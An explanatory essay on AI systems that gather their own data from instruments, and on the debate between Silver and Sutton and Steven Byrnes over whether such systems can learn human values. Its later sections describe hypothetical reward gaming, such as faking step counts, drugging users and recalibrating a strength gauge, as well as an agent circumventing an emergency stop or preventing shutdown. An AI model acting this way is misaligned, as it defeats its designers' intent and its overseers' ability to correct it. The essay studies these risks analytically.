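# What it means for alignment when AI systems gather their own data from instruments

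## How AI systems gather and learn from their own measurements

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, including in situations nobody planned for. Much of this work relies on data that people made. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns first from a vast amount of human writing and then from examples and ratings that people supply. This data contains a lot of information about what people value, approve of and object to.

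Some AI systems now collect part of their own data. In a laboratory, for example, software picks the next experiment, a machine carries it out, a sensor takes a reading, and the software learns from the result. Telescopes, Mars rovers and weather balloons are used in similar ways. Instrument data means readings from sensors or laboratory equipment, as opposed to text, labels or ratings from people. It can reach a model without anyone writing, selecting or checking it. Researchers disagree about how this affects alignment. Some expect measured outcomes to guide an AI better than human opinion does, while others argue that an AI without human text would have no source of human values. The effect depends largely on how the systems work and what people still contribute to them.

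### One loop in a laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. Zheng, Blake and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Approach Capturing Hidden Parameters in Autonomous Thin-Film Deposition*, built a fairly small one at the University of Chicago. It heats silver in a vacuum until the metal evaporates and settles on a piece of glass as a thin film. The goal is a film that reflects a chosen share of light at a chosen wavelength. Simple physics does not give the right settings, because the film's porosity, grain size and thickness all affect the result.

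The software uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the film's reflectivity for any combination of settings and estimates how far off each prediction may be. To get it started, the researchers had the machine grow nine films at evenly spaced temperatures between 820 and 880 °C. After that, the loop ran by itself.

1. Propose. The software searches the temperature range for the point where its predictions are most uncertain, relative to the time the film would take to grow.
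2. Make. A robotic holder with 72 slots exposes a fresh piece of glass, and silver settles on it at the chosen temperature.
3. Measure. Five lasers of different colours take turns shining on the film as it grows, and detectors record how much light bounces off and how much passes through.
4. Interpret. The computer divides the reflected power by the sum of reflected and transmitted power. One entry in the data reads, in effect: 872.5 °C, 32 seconds, 689 nanometres, 0.044.
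5. Update. The model takes in the new numbers, and its uncertainty shrinks around the settings it has just tried.
6. Choose again. The loop ran eight times, until the largest remaining uncertainty stopped falling.

The list leaves out a calibration step that turned out to matter. When the researchers grew 24 films with identical settings, the share of light the films reflected at one wavelength varied, with a standard deviation of 0.061, probably because of small differences in the glass and in the gases left in the chamber. So the machine first deposits a thin calibration layer under fixed conditions and measures it, and the model uses that measurement as an additional input. This explained only part of the variation.

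Zheng and colleagues then asked the system for seven specific results, which it reached in an average of 2.3 attempts. It needed two attempts for each of the five simpler requests, whereas a comparison model trained on the same number of evenly spaced films needed 3.6. The comparison model also lacked the calibration layer, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from letting software choose its own data. Over the whole run, the system grew 38 films and collected more than 20,000 data points without human intervention.

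The formula that picks the next measurement is the acquisition rule. The Chicago rule chases uncertainty alone, because its designers wanted a map of the whole range. Most laboratories want the best material they can find, and for that the usual method is Bayesian optimisation, which Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, call the most widely adopted approach in the field. A statistical model stands in for the real experiment, and an acquisition rule uses the model's output to select the next trial. One of the simplest such rules is:

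score = predicted value + *k* × uncertainty

Suppose a laboratory wants the catalyst with the highest yield and has two candidates (the numbers are invented). The model predicts a yield of 70 for catalyst A, give or take 2, and 64 for catalyst B, give or take 6. With *k* set to 1, A scores 72 and B scores 70, so the laboratory makes A. With *k* set to 2, A scores 74 and B scores 76, so the laboratory makes B. B has the lower predicted yield, but it might still be very good. If B then yields 61, the model's estimate for B falls to about 61 with an uncertainty of perhaps 1, B's score drops to 63, and the laboratory makes A next. If B had yielded 75, the following experiments would probably have clustered around B.

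The person who set *k* never looked at either catalyst, but the value they chose decided which one entered the data first, and every later choice builds on it. The sign of the uncertainty term also matters. Once the Chicago system moves from learning to filling requests, its formula adds uncertainty to a penalty, so uncertainty that counted in an option's favor a day earlier now counts against it.

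People also have to write down what counts as a good result. Canty, Bennett and colleagues point out in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that successful closed loops have needed clear constraints and a robust reward structure, and that some goals are hard to specify this way. A Gaussian process can't optimize for "sustainability" directly, so someone has to turn it into measures such as toxicity scores, waste and cost, each of which raises its own questions about which test to use.

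Some of these "self-driving" laboratories are only partly automated. In the A-Lab, a well-known materials laboratory, robots carry samples between stations. But *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) describes a system in which a person carries each finished sample to the measuring instrument, and automation resumes from there. Canty and colleagues note that even claims of "no human intervention" often don't count restocking and maintenance.

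### Choosing where to look

An autonomous observation system can only decide where to point its instruments, not make its own samples, but that decision shapes the data just as much as making samples would.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile images the southern sky every few nights. Its ten-year survey began at the end of June 2026 (US Department of Energy, *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie*, 2026). A scheduling program chooses the next patch of sky by scoring candidates on survey goals, weather, sky brightness and past coverage. *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity System in the First Year of Operations* (MacBride, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes how people set these goals. Astronomers propose observing strategies, and a standing committee recommends one to the observatory's director. The survey reserves 3% of its time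 for urgent targets, such as the possible source of a gravitational wave. Automated criteria trigger most of these interruptions. Someone is always on call to manage them, and an advisory committee decides on unusual events that do not meet the standard criteria.

Software picks the Rubin Observatory's targets under a strategy people set. After each observation, software subtracts an older image of the same patch of sky from the new one and, within two minutes, publishes an alert for everything that has changed. The observatory issued 800,000 alerts on the night of 24 February 2026 and expects the number to reach seven million a night. That is more than any group of astronomers could read, so machine-learning services called brokers sort and classify the alerts, and scientists write filters to pull out what they need. A simple filter the observatory gives as an example passes anything brighter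 than a set magnitude that is less than six days old and has two earlier detections. The classifiers and filters help determine which objects other telescopes follow up.

On Mars, the Perseverance rover often finishes a drive hours before its operators can see where it has stopped. AEGIS, a program from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), uses that time to choose rocks to study. It takes a photograph, finds the outlines of rocks, filters and ranks them by properties such as size, brightness, shape and distance, and points an instrument at the top-ranked one. The instrument fires a laser at the rock to measure its chemistry. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) reports 170 targets by September 2024. During one 83-day stretch of driving, AEGIS selected 56 of the 112 targets that the laser measured.

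AEGIS picks which rock to measure using a ranking set by the mission team. The default setting favours pale outcrop because bedrock at the site is usually lighter than the loose soil around it. Where there is little rock, the same setting sometimes selects pale soil between dark stones. The scientists can still use these measurements, but the selections are a small example of a ranking formula working as written in conditions its designers did not have in mind.

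Dynamic Targeting, another JPL project, makes a similar decision from orbit. Clouds block the view of Earth-observing satellites up to two-thirds of the time. In a July 2025 test, a small satellite tilted forward, photographed the ground ahead, ran the image through software that had learned to recognise clouds, and then tilted back to photograph only the clear areas. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) reports that the whole sequence took 60 to 90 seconds, with no person involved. The onboard planner chose the targets, but the project team had decided that it should avoid clouds. In the next planned test, the satellite will look for storms instead. A follow-on project, NASA's *FAME*, extends the method to several spacecraft that allocate observations without a central mission controller.

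The balloon company WindBorne comes closest to a closed loop, in which a model helps decide where its own data is collected. Its balloons steer by changing altitude to catch different winds. According to WindBorne (2024), software on the ground plans each flight using the company's forecasting model, WeatherMesh, while staff monitor the fleet and can step in at any time. The balloons' readings of temperature, humidity, pressure and wind then go back into WeatherMesh and help correct its forecasts. *The Design and Performance of Meteorological Sensors for WindBorne Global Sounding Balloons* (2026) reports that more than 5,500 balloons had flown by December 2025, with about 90 in the air on average.

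A model can take a reading as input, or it can train on the reading, which changes the model. The difference matters for alignment. WindBorne trained WeatherMesh on ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather, and uses fresh observations as input to correct the model's estimate of the present atmosphere before each forecast, although the company's 2024 account also mentions training on live data. The mission team revises AEGIS's ranking based on what the laser finds; AEGIS does not do this itself. Of the systems described so far, the silver-film laboratory is the clearest case of software that both chooses its data and learns from it, but its model is tiny.

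### How models learn

A neural network is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters, a little at a time, so that the formula's output scores better on some measure. Large language models are trained in stages, each with a different measure.

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts the next fragment of text, over trillions of fragments. This can teach the model about human values without anyone labeling the text as a lesson in ethics. For example, predicting how a letter of complaint continues is easier for a model whose parameters reflect what people tend to complain about. The same is true of apologies, court judgments and advice columns.

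Post-training covers the later stages, which shape behaviour. Developers usually begin with examples of good answers. They then turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, receives a number called a reward, and has its parameters adjusted so that high-reward attempts become more likely. The reward has to come from somewhere. In learning from human ratings, people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the comparisons. The standard version gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

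probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If A scores one point above B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The main model then trains on the reward model's scores for far more answers than any group of people could rate. Human judgement shapes all of this training, but mostly through the reward model, which approximates it from a limited sample.

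A reward can also be a grounded reward, which is computed from measured outcomes in the world instead of from a person's view of the action. For example, it can depend on whether a program passes its tests, or whether a silver film's reflectivity is within 0.025 of the requested value. Physical experiments produce these rewards slowly. Zheng and colleagues considered reinforcement learning for finer control of their films, and noted that it typically needs many training trials. A language model can attempt thousands of coding problems in the time it takes to grow a film.

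### What people supply

People write, select, label and rate training data. Each of these steps can supply a value signal, meaning information about what people want or object to. Each can also provide a chance to catch mistakes and a record of where the data came from and what has happened to it since, called its provenance.

| What people do | Value signal | Provenance | Error checking |
|---|---|---|---|
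| Write text | Praise, blame, advice, law, complaint | Often an author, a date and a publisher | Authors revise, and readers dispute |
| Select sources | Decisions about what is harmful or worthless | A list of sources and filters | Filters remove spam, duplicates and known fakes |
| Label examples | Which distinctions matter to people | Who labelled what, and under which instructions | Disagreement between labellers exposes mistakes |
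| Rate answers | Direct approval and disapproval | Who rated what, and when | Raters catch some false or offensive answers |

The table makes current practice look better than it is. Nobody reads a whole pretraining corpus, so people write filters, look at samples and hope the samples are representative. Much web text no longer has a recorded author or date, some of it now comes from other AI systems, and raters make mistakes and can be swayed by a confident tone. It is fairer to compare instrument data with this patchy supervision than with careful human curation of everything, which isn't available.

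The Chicago laboratory's entry (872.5 °C, 32 seconds, 689 nanometres, 0.044) contains no information about human values. Its provenance is better than that of most web pages, though, because the machine logged the temperature, the time and the laser. Later numbers can also be checked against the calibration layer and the repeated measurements. The human contribution has moved earlier in the process. People chose the temperature range, the five wavelengths, the tolerance for success and the formula for picking the next film before any of the data existed.

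A machine's log has limits too. Zheng and colleagues grew 24 films under the same settings, but the films differed because of conditions the settings did not capture. The team caught the problem because they looked for it. A log of settings also doesn't record why anyone wanted the film.

### Three cases

Much of the argument about self-gathered data goes wrong because it treats systems as alike when they contain very different amounts of human material. There are three cases to distinguish.

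Some language models already plan experiments or operate equipment, and receive the results as input, much like a document that a user pastes into a chat. The model's parameters don't change, so it keeps whatever it learned from human writing and ratings. Lee and colleagues describe a hybrid called BORA, in which Bayesian optimisation chooses experiments until it stops making progress, and a language model then examines the data so far and suggests new hypotheses. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have connected a language model to an automated biology laboratory. The practice is young, however. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, call the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal", and in the mode of research they envisage, scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

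One partial example of a text-trained model trained further on measurements is ether0, a chemistry model that the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2025. FutureHouse made it by applying reinforcement learning to an existing language model, using chemistry problems, many of them built on experimental results. This training changed the model's parameters, but the data came largely from existing collections, not from measurements the model had gathered. A fuller version would use a laboratory's own results to update a large model's parameters as they arrive. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for building this in *Position*. They would start with a model pretrained on text and other data, post-train it for scientific work, and then adjust a small part of it after each round of experiments, using updates that take little compute. The highest of their four levels of autonomy is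 a laboratory that learns continually and improves itself, and they describe current systems as "far from fully autonomous".

Existing models trained only on measurements are narrow. The silver-film model, for example, has never processed text, and some weather models now train directly on raw observations. WeatherMesh is a less pure example because it trains on ERA5, which combines old observations with a human-built physical model of the atmosphere. A general-purpose system that learns from sensors and experiments without any human text has been proposed but not built. Such a system could not take instructions in English unless someone gave it another way to process language, and its only information about human wishes would be what its sensors happened to pick up or its designers wrote into its goals.

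The narrow models are poor evidence about that proposal. A Gaussian process with four inputs can go wrong because of a bad formula or a contaminated chamber, but it has no plans or broader model of the world in which a lack of human values could show up.

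## The view that measured outcomes can guide an AI better than human judgement

David Silver and Richard Sutton defend the idea of a general-purpose AI system that learns mostly from its own observations. Silver led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning. Their April 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argues that human data is running out as a source of progress and that AI agents (systems that act as well as answer) will soon learn mainly from the consequences of what they do. Such an agent might monitor environmental sensors, operate a telescope remotely or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

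Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems, as a precedent. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. They expect that in other fields, too, the data from an agent's own experience will eventually far exceed the human data it began with.

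### Judging an action before and after its outcome

Silver and Sutton object to human ratings mainly because people give them before seeing the results. An expert might rate a proposed experiment that nobody has run, or health advice that nobody has followed. They call this prejudgement, and they argue that it usually limits how well an agent can perform, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue.

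In an invented example, an agent proposes three alloy recipes, and a metallurgist scores them out of ten before anyone makes them. The first looks like standard practice and gets 8, the second gets 6, and the third looks odd and gets 3. When tested, the alloys break at 900, 1,000 and 1,300 megapascals respectively, so the third is the strongest. If the agent trains on the metallurgist's scores, it learns to produce recipes like the first, and more training makes it better at doing so. If it trains on measured breaking strength instead, it can discover that the third recipe is stronger by testing it once.

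Grounded rewards include the breaking strength of a material, exam results for a language tutor, resting heart rate for a fitness assistant and carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on global warming. People can supply grounded rewards too. Silver and Sutton count a user's report that a cake tasted good, since the user has eaten the cake. They distinguish between judging an action before its consequences are known and judging it afterwards, which makes their position more moderate than a plan to remove people from training.

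Human judgement probably limits an AI less than proponents of this view suggest. People can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced. A rater's limit is therefore what they can recognise, and they can recognise more with tools and time.

Go offers some support for the argument. Huang and Lin recall in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that when DeepMind stopped training its program on human games and had it learn only by playing itself, its Elo score, which is based on game results, rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000. This support is limited because the human data DeepMind removed consisted of games to imitate rather than ratings to maximise, and because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at Go.

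Liam Fedus helped create ChatGPT and later ran post-training at OpenAI. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus* (2026) reports his view that reward models built from human preferences mostly capture style, intent and form, and are insensitive to whether the mathematics, code or facts are right. He credits the rise of coding agents to rewards that a computer can verify, together with more computation when answering. Proof-checking software can similarly verify formal proofs in mathematics. In both fields the check is fast, easy to run and hard to dispute, but most things people want from an AI can't be checked this way.

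Silver and Sutton extend the argument from rewards to reasoning. A model trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Experiments took people from one way of thinking to the next, and Silver and Sutton write that an agent without them becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". This history is a good reason to give AI systems access to experiments, but a weaker reason to give them less human text, because the physicists who went beyond Newton had first studied his work.

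### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton list profit, likes, energy consumption and pain among the possible grounded signals. They accept that people could not steer an agent that maximised any one of these, so they propose a scheme with two levels, which they describe in words. In symbols, let *s* be all the signals the agent can measure, and let *θ* be the adjustable parameters of a reward function *r*, which turns those signals into one number.

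Lower level: the agent chooses its behaviour *π* to maximise the total of *r*_θ(*s*) over time.

At the upper level, the system adjusts *θ* to maximise *U*(*π*_θ), where *π*_θ is the behaviour that *θ* produces and *U* is how satisfied users are with that behaviour.

In the essay's version, *r* is a neural network that also takes in the agent's conversations with the user. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later complaints would change how it combines them.

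A simpler reward function is enough to show the mechanism. Take an agent looking for a strong alloy, with the reward

score = strength in megapascals ÷ 100 − *w* × percentage of beryllium

Beryllium strengthens some alloys, but its dust can cause a serious lung disease. The adjustable parameter is *w*, which starts at 0 because nobody has mentioned toxicity. Each time users object to the alloy they receive, the system raises *w* by 1.5. The alloys and figures here are invented.

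| Alloy | Strength | Beryllium | Score, *w* = 0 | Score, *w* = 1.5 | Score, *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 900 | 0% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Q | 1,100 | 0.5% | 11 | 10.25 | 9.5 |
| R | 1,400 | 2% | 14 | 11 | 8 |

The agent first makes R. Users object and *w* rises to 1.5, but R still has the highest score, so the agent makes it again. After a second objection, *w* rises to 3 and the agent switches to Q. If the users accept half a percent of beryllium, *w* stays at 3.

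Two complaints have changed the score of every beryllium alloy the agent will consider, including thousands that no person will look at. The scheme is attractive because, as Silver and Sutton say, a little human data can direct a lot of autonomous learning. But users had to receive a toxic alloy twice before anything changed, and the correction worked only because the laboratory measured beryllium content. If it had recorded only strength, no value of *w* could have expressed the users' objection.

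The correction is also narrow. Suppose the agent now finds an alloy with a strength of 1,200, no beryllium and a lot of cadmium, which is also poisonous. It scores 12, easily the highest score. A human colleague who had heard the complaints about beryllium would have ruled out cadmium without being asked. A neural network might too, if it had learned from human writing what people mean by "toxic", but its values would then come from that writing. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further, arguing that the scheme leaves the technical problem of alignment unsolved.

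According to the essay, user feedback can be viewed as the agent's overall objective, with the measured signals as a means of reaching it. An agent could then satisfy users by making better alloys or by making alloys whose faults take a long time to show. AI systems have already gamed their rewards in experiments.

### What they concede and what they claim about safety

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. People have fewer chances to intervene when an agent pursues a goal for months than when a chatbot stops after every answer. Systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. That risk is partly a design choice, because Silver and Sutton look forward to agents that reason in something more efficient than human language, and people can't read that reasoning.

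They also describe some benefits to weigh against these risks, beginning with adaptability. When equipment fails or a pandemic changes what people need, a fixed system carries on unchanged, but a learning agent can adjust. It could also detect that its behaviour is causing concern or distress and change that behaviour.

Detecting people's alarm is easier than making an agent act on it. With *w* at 0, the reward still favours R even after the agent detects the technicians' alarm about beryllium. The alarm affects the agent's choice only if someone designs the reward to penalise it. Adaptability can also work against human oversight. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is an agent that learns to circumvent malfunctioning hardware, and an agent rewarded only for output could treat an emergency stop as a malfunction and learn to circumvent that too.

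Silver and Sutton also claim that people can correct a bad reward step by step. They use the standard example of an AI told to maximise paperclips, and suggest that signs of human concern could change its reward before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. People already manage one another this way, revising a target when somebody games it. Silver and Sutton add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

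Someone who stops the paperclip factory before it causes disaster is judging where it is heading, and Silver and Sutton blame judging actions ahead of their full consequences for holding agents back. They could reply that the first million paperclips are already a measured outcome. That seems fair for harms that build up gradually and in plain view, but it doesn't help much with harms that arrive all at once or take years to show. Silver and Sutton also want agents to take steps that are detrimental in the short term but beneficial later. A user who sees such a step would have to work out whether it is a mistake or a useful part of a longer plan.

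### How much physical experiments slow things down

Silver and Sutton's remaining safety claim is that the time needed for real-world testing may act as "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. A new drug, for example, needs trials that take time however clever its design.

More laboratories would weaken the brake without removing it. Suppose one test of an alloy takes two days. A laboratory with a single production line needs 2,000 days for 1,000 tests, and one with 100 lines needs 20. If the search takes ten rounds, each of which depends on the results of the last, it will take 20 days even with a million lines:

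shortest possible time = number of dependent rounds × time per round

Parallel equipment speeds up a search with many independent experiments much more than one in which each experiment depends on the last, although trying more options in each round may reduce the number of rounds. Longer operating hours also help, and *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock. Longer hours don't shorten individual steps, such as heating an alloy in a furnace for two days.

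Computation can cut the number of experiments by ruling out bad candidates first. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026) describes a search for superconductors by ElementsClaw, an AI agent from two Chinese universities, Alibaba's research academy and others. It screened 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 hours of graphics-processor time and picked out 68,000 possible superconductors. The main database of known superconductors took decades to reach about 2,000. The researchers then made four of the candidates and confirmed that they superconduct. At 100 candidates a day, a laboratory would need almost two years to test the rest.

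So the slow step becomes making candidates rather than finding them. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, which tests language models on finding new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips, has a similar result. All seven models in its table found new materials by calculation, up to an average of four per run, but only one model found a material with a plausible route to making it, and it found just one. Stronger models have appeared since and could get better at planning a synthesis, but heating the powder will still take as long as before.

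The claim about time holds up fairly well for materials and medicine, but it is much weaker for self-improvement. An AI that improves AI mostly needs better code, mathematics and training methods, which it can test on computers. As an example of the pace of such work, 机器之心 reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one batch in October 2026, and that each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT's most intensive reasoning mode.

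### Periodic Labs

Fedus left OpenAI in 2025 and founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led materials research at DeepMind. The company raised $300 million to build an AI scientist and a laboratory for it to work in. Its launch statement, *Accelerate science*, contains the slogan "nature is the RL environment", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* describes the plan as replacing the reward based on human preferences with a physical one.

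Fedus's reasons concern the quality of the scientific literature. Two groups can run the same experiment and get different results. A sentence such as "we synthesised this material" leaves out the many choices the researchers made. And scientists rarely publish failures. If nine attempts in ten fail and only the tenth reaches a journal, a model trained on journals will greatly overestimate how often experiments work. A laboratory that keeps all ten results gives the model a more accurate picture. This is probably the best argument anyone in the field has made for instrument data, because it identifies a specific error in human text and a way to fix it.

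The first large product of this approach is Periodic Neon, a trillion-parameter model. According to the Chinese news site 网易's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026), Periodic started with Kimi K2.6, an openly available language model, and trained it further on papers, code and data from its own laboratory, which now runs 24 hours a day. Periodic then applied reinforcement learning using its own experimental data. Neon is a fuller example than ether0 of a text-trained model that learns from measurements, because its measurements come from Periodic's own instruments.

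Neon is trained to work out what an experiment has produced. A finished sample usually contains leftover ingredients and by-products as well as the intended material. Researchers fire X-rays at it and infer its contents from the pattern of scattered rays, which can take an expert hours when several patterns overlap. On a test of 134 real samples, Neon succeeded 55.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for Kimi K2.6 without the extra training. It also beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same software tools. Neon again outperformed the leading general models on a further 198 experiments with combinations of elements absent from its training.

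Neon does far better than Kimi, though the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the laboratory's data and how much from the extra papers and code. Neon exists because researchers often don't know what they have made until someone interprets the X-ray pattern, and it still gets almost half of the test samples wrong. A person or a model therefore has to interpret the experiment's output before it can be used as a reward. This complicates the claim in a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs* that when you predict a material's properties and then make it, "you know definitively whether you were right".

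People remain involved in other ways. Fedus says that old simulation data is nearly useless without a record of what its makers were trying to find out and whether the result counted as a success. To capture this, Periodic had its scientists wear cameras around the laboratory. They disliked it, so the company settled for voice notes and uploaded notebook pages. Even while the laboratory was small, its staff said they could not make sense of all the data and needed help.

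Neon also starts with whatever Kimi learned from human writing, so Periodic does not rely on X-ray patterns to teach it what people value. The company is betting that experiments are a better guide to facts about materials than human opinion is. One can accept that and still doubt that measured outcomes are a better guide to what an AI should want. Periodic is now extending Neon to planning experiments and deciding which to run next, which more often raises questions about what is worth making and at what risk.

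### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, a larger bet on this view. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round. Sovereign AI, a UK government fund, has also invested. In September the company confirmed to Kahn that it had hired six senior people it calls cofounders, but declined to comment further.

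Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia co-led the funding round, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" with no pretraining, no imitation and no human data. It would learn everything from basic movement to scientific discovery through the consequences of its own actions "in a world built to teach it". That world is simulated, at least during development. Silver presents the simulation as a safety advantage in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, a Wired interview from April 2026. He says researchers can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones, and "see what kind of behavior emerges".

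Simulation has the benefit of letting researchers watch an agent before it can hurt anyone. What they learn will depend on who else is in the simulation. An agent may treat others well because they are useful to it or can retaliate, so a revealing test would include weaker agents that can neither help it nor retaliate. Moving to simulation also removes some of the reassurances in the 2025 essay. Simulated experiments run as fast as the computers allow, so progress is no longer slowed by the time physical experiments take. The agent also can't respond to human distress, or have its reward corrected by users, unless people or convincing imitations of them take part.

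Simulation also limits what the agent can discover. Self-play worked in Go because the rules define the whole game, so a program can simulate it completely. Huang and Lin imagine a superlearner that derives the laws of physics from first principles, but in a simulated world it would be deriving the laws that programmers had put there, and it would need instruments to discover new physics.

Sutton has taken a different approach, founding Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations for as long as it operates. If they are right, an agent that first learns in a simulation will have to keep learning after it leaves, so the good behaviour that researchers observed in the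 simulation will be evidence about an earlier version of the agent.

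## The view that an AI without human text has no source of human values

Like Silver and Sutton, Steven Byrnes expects powerful AI to come from agents that learn mainly by acting and seeing what happens. But he thinks an agent built to their plan would not care whether people, including its own programmers, live or die, and would cooperate only as long as it benefited from doing so.

Byrnes trained as a physicist and now studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute. He answered their essay the same month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He extended the argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

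### Watching people and caring about them

Suppose you see a man named Ahmed standing in a queue. After a few minutes he gets an ice cream, and nobody minds. You have learned something about what he wants, and that you could queue too and get the same result. But unless you already like ice cream, you have no reason to do it.

This is Byrnes's version of the gap between "is" and "ought", which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. Hume argued that no list of facts logically entails a duty. Byrnes makes a related claim about motivation, that an agent can store any number of facts about people without coming to want to treat them well.

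Knowing what people feel doesn't give an AI human values either. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking in order to kill them. Most people who see Ahmed do more than learn a fact. They might feel sorry for him, or want to join a queue that someone they admire has joined. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which he regards as part of the brain's reward system. An AI would have such drives only if someone built them in.

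A laboratory agent might have years of camera footage and a reward based on the strength of the alloys it makes. It would learn that technicians put on gloves before touching cadmium and could predict this almost perfectly, but the prediction would matter to it only where the technicians affected an alloy's strength. On Byrnes's account, even if physical data revealed everything about people's wishes, the agent would learn those wishes only as facts.

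### How predicting text becomes behaving like people

Language models get around this problem without any wish to imitate people. If the next letter in a text is "a", pretraining adjusts the model to predict "a". When someone later uses the model, its predictions become its output, so it does what the people who wrote the text did.

People don't automatically imitate what they learn to predict. Hearing someone speak improves your predictions of sounds, but speaking requires commands to your own larynx, and there is no simple way to convert those predictions into commands. People imitate when they want to. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

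A language model is considerate mainly because much of the writing it learned from was considerate. In that writing, people who behave kindly usually aren't hiding bad intentions. Byrnes therefore accepts a chatbot's kindness as real but limited evidence that the chatbot isn't hiding them either.

He estimates that imitation explains 99% of what today's language models do competently. In an example he says is partly made up, a model with random parameters has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on ratings raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems raises it to 30%. Pretraining therefore multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and the later stages together multiply it by 300. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement, slightly less than his estimate.

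The measure is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because much of that large improvement is probably progress from random characters to readable mathematics. It is little evidence of whether a model choosing between a safe experiment and a faster one will draw on human writing or on the last stage of its training.

In the 2026 post Byrnes turns this into a dilemma. He sees only two ways for an AI to find actions that achieve impressive things. It can imitate people or search for whatever brings about the results it wants, which he calls consequentialism. If language models keep relying on imitation, he argues, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and some other kind of AI will. If someone modifies them to get far beyond it, they will be relying on consequentialism. Either way, he concludes, superintelligence will come from consequentialism, which he considers ruthless by default.

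Byrnes expected the first outcome. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 suggest that text-trained models can go further beyond existing work than he thought. They don't refute the dilemma, because a computer can check a proof, and training on those checks moves towards the second outcome. But they make the middle ground, where models learn from both people and results, more important than it is in his argument.

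Sutton describes language models in much the same way, but he considers their imitation of people a defect, while Byrnes finds it reassuring. Talking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that language models learn what a person did in a situation, when they should be learning what happens. He doesn't think imitation gives an agent a useful start on learning from experience.

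### Why adjusting the reward may not help

Specification gaming means scoring well on the reward as written while failing to do what its designers intended. Byrnes gives examples using Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant, whose reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps. The assistant could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker or drug the user to sleep. If it were powerful enough, it could force the user to exercise and stop anyone from turning it off.

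Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme, in which users' satisfaction adjusts how the agent combines its signals, is meant to catch such mistakes. Byrnes pictures a hundred signals, each with an adjustable weight, and calls the result "a 100-dimensional snake pit". In the notation of the previous section, the scheme searches for the *θ* whose behaviour *π*_θ satisfies users most. If *π*_θ is dangerous for every available *θ*, any behaviour the scheme selects will be dangerous.

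The invented alloy laboratory shows how this could happen. After two complaints raised the penalty *w* on beryllium from 0 to 3, the agent switched to a less toxic alloy. Now suppose the agent can also recalibrate the strength gauge so that it reads 5,000 megapascals for anything. A beryllium-free alloy then scores 5,000 ÷ 100 = 50, whatever the value of *w*. The best score with an accurate gauge was 14 in the example, so adjusting *w* cannot remove the incentive to tamper with the gauge.

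But if the agent can only name an alloy and has no access to the gauge, the scheme works as Silver and Sutton hoped. Whether every reward in a set is dangerous depends on both the formulas and what the agent can do. Byrnes's premise is plausible for the agent he has in mind, which can do almost anything a person can, but much less plausible for a machine with 72 pieces of glass and a heater.

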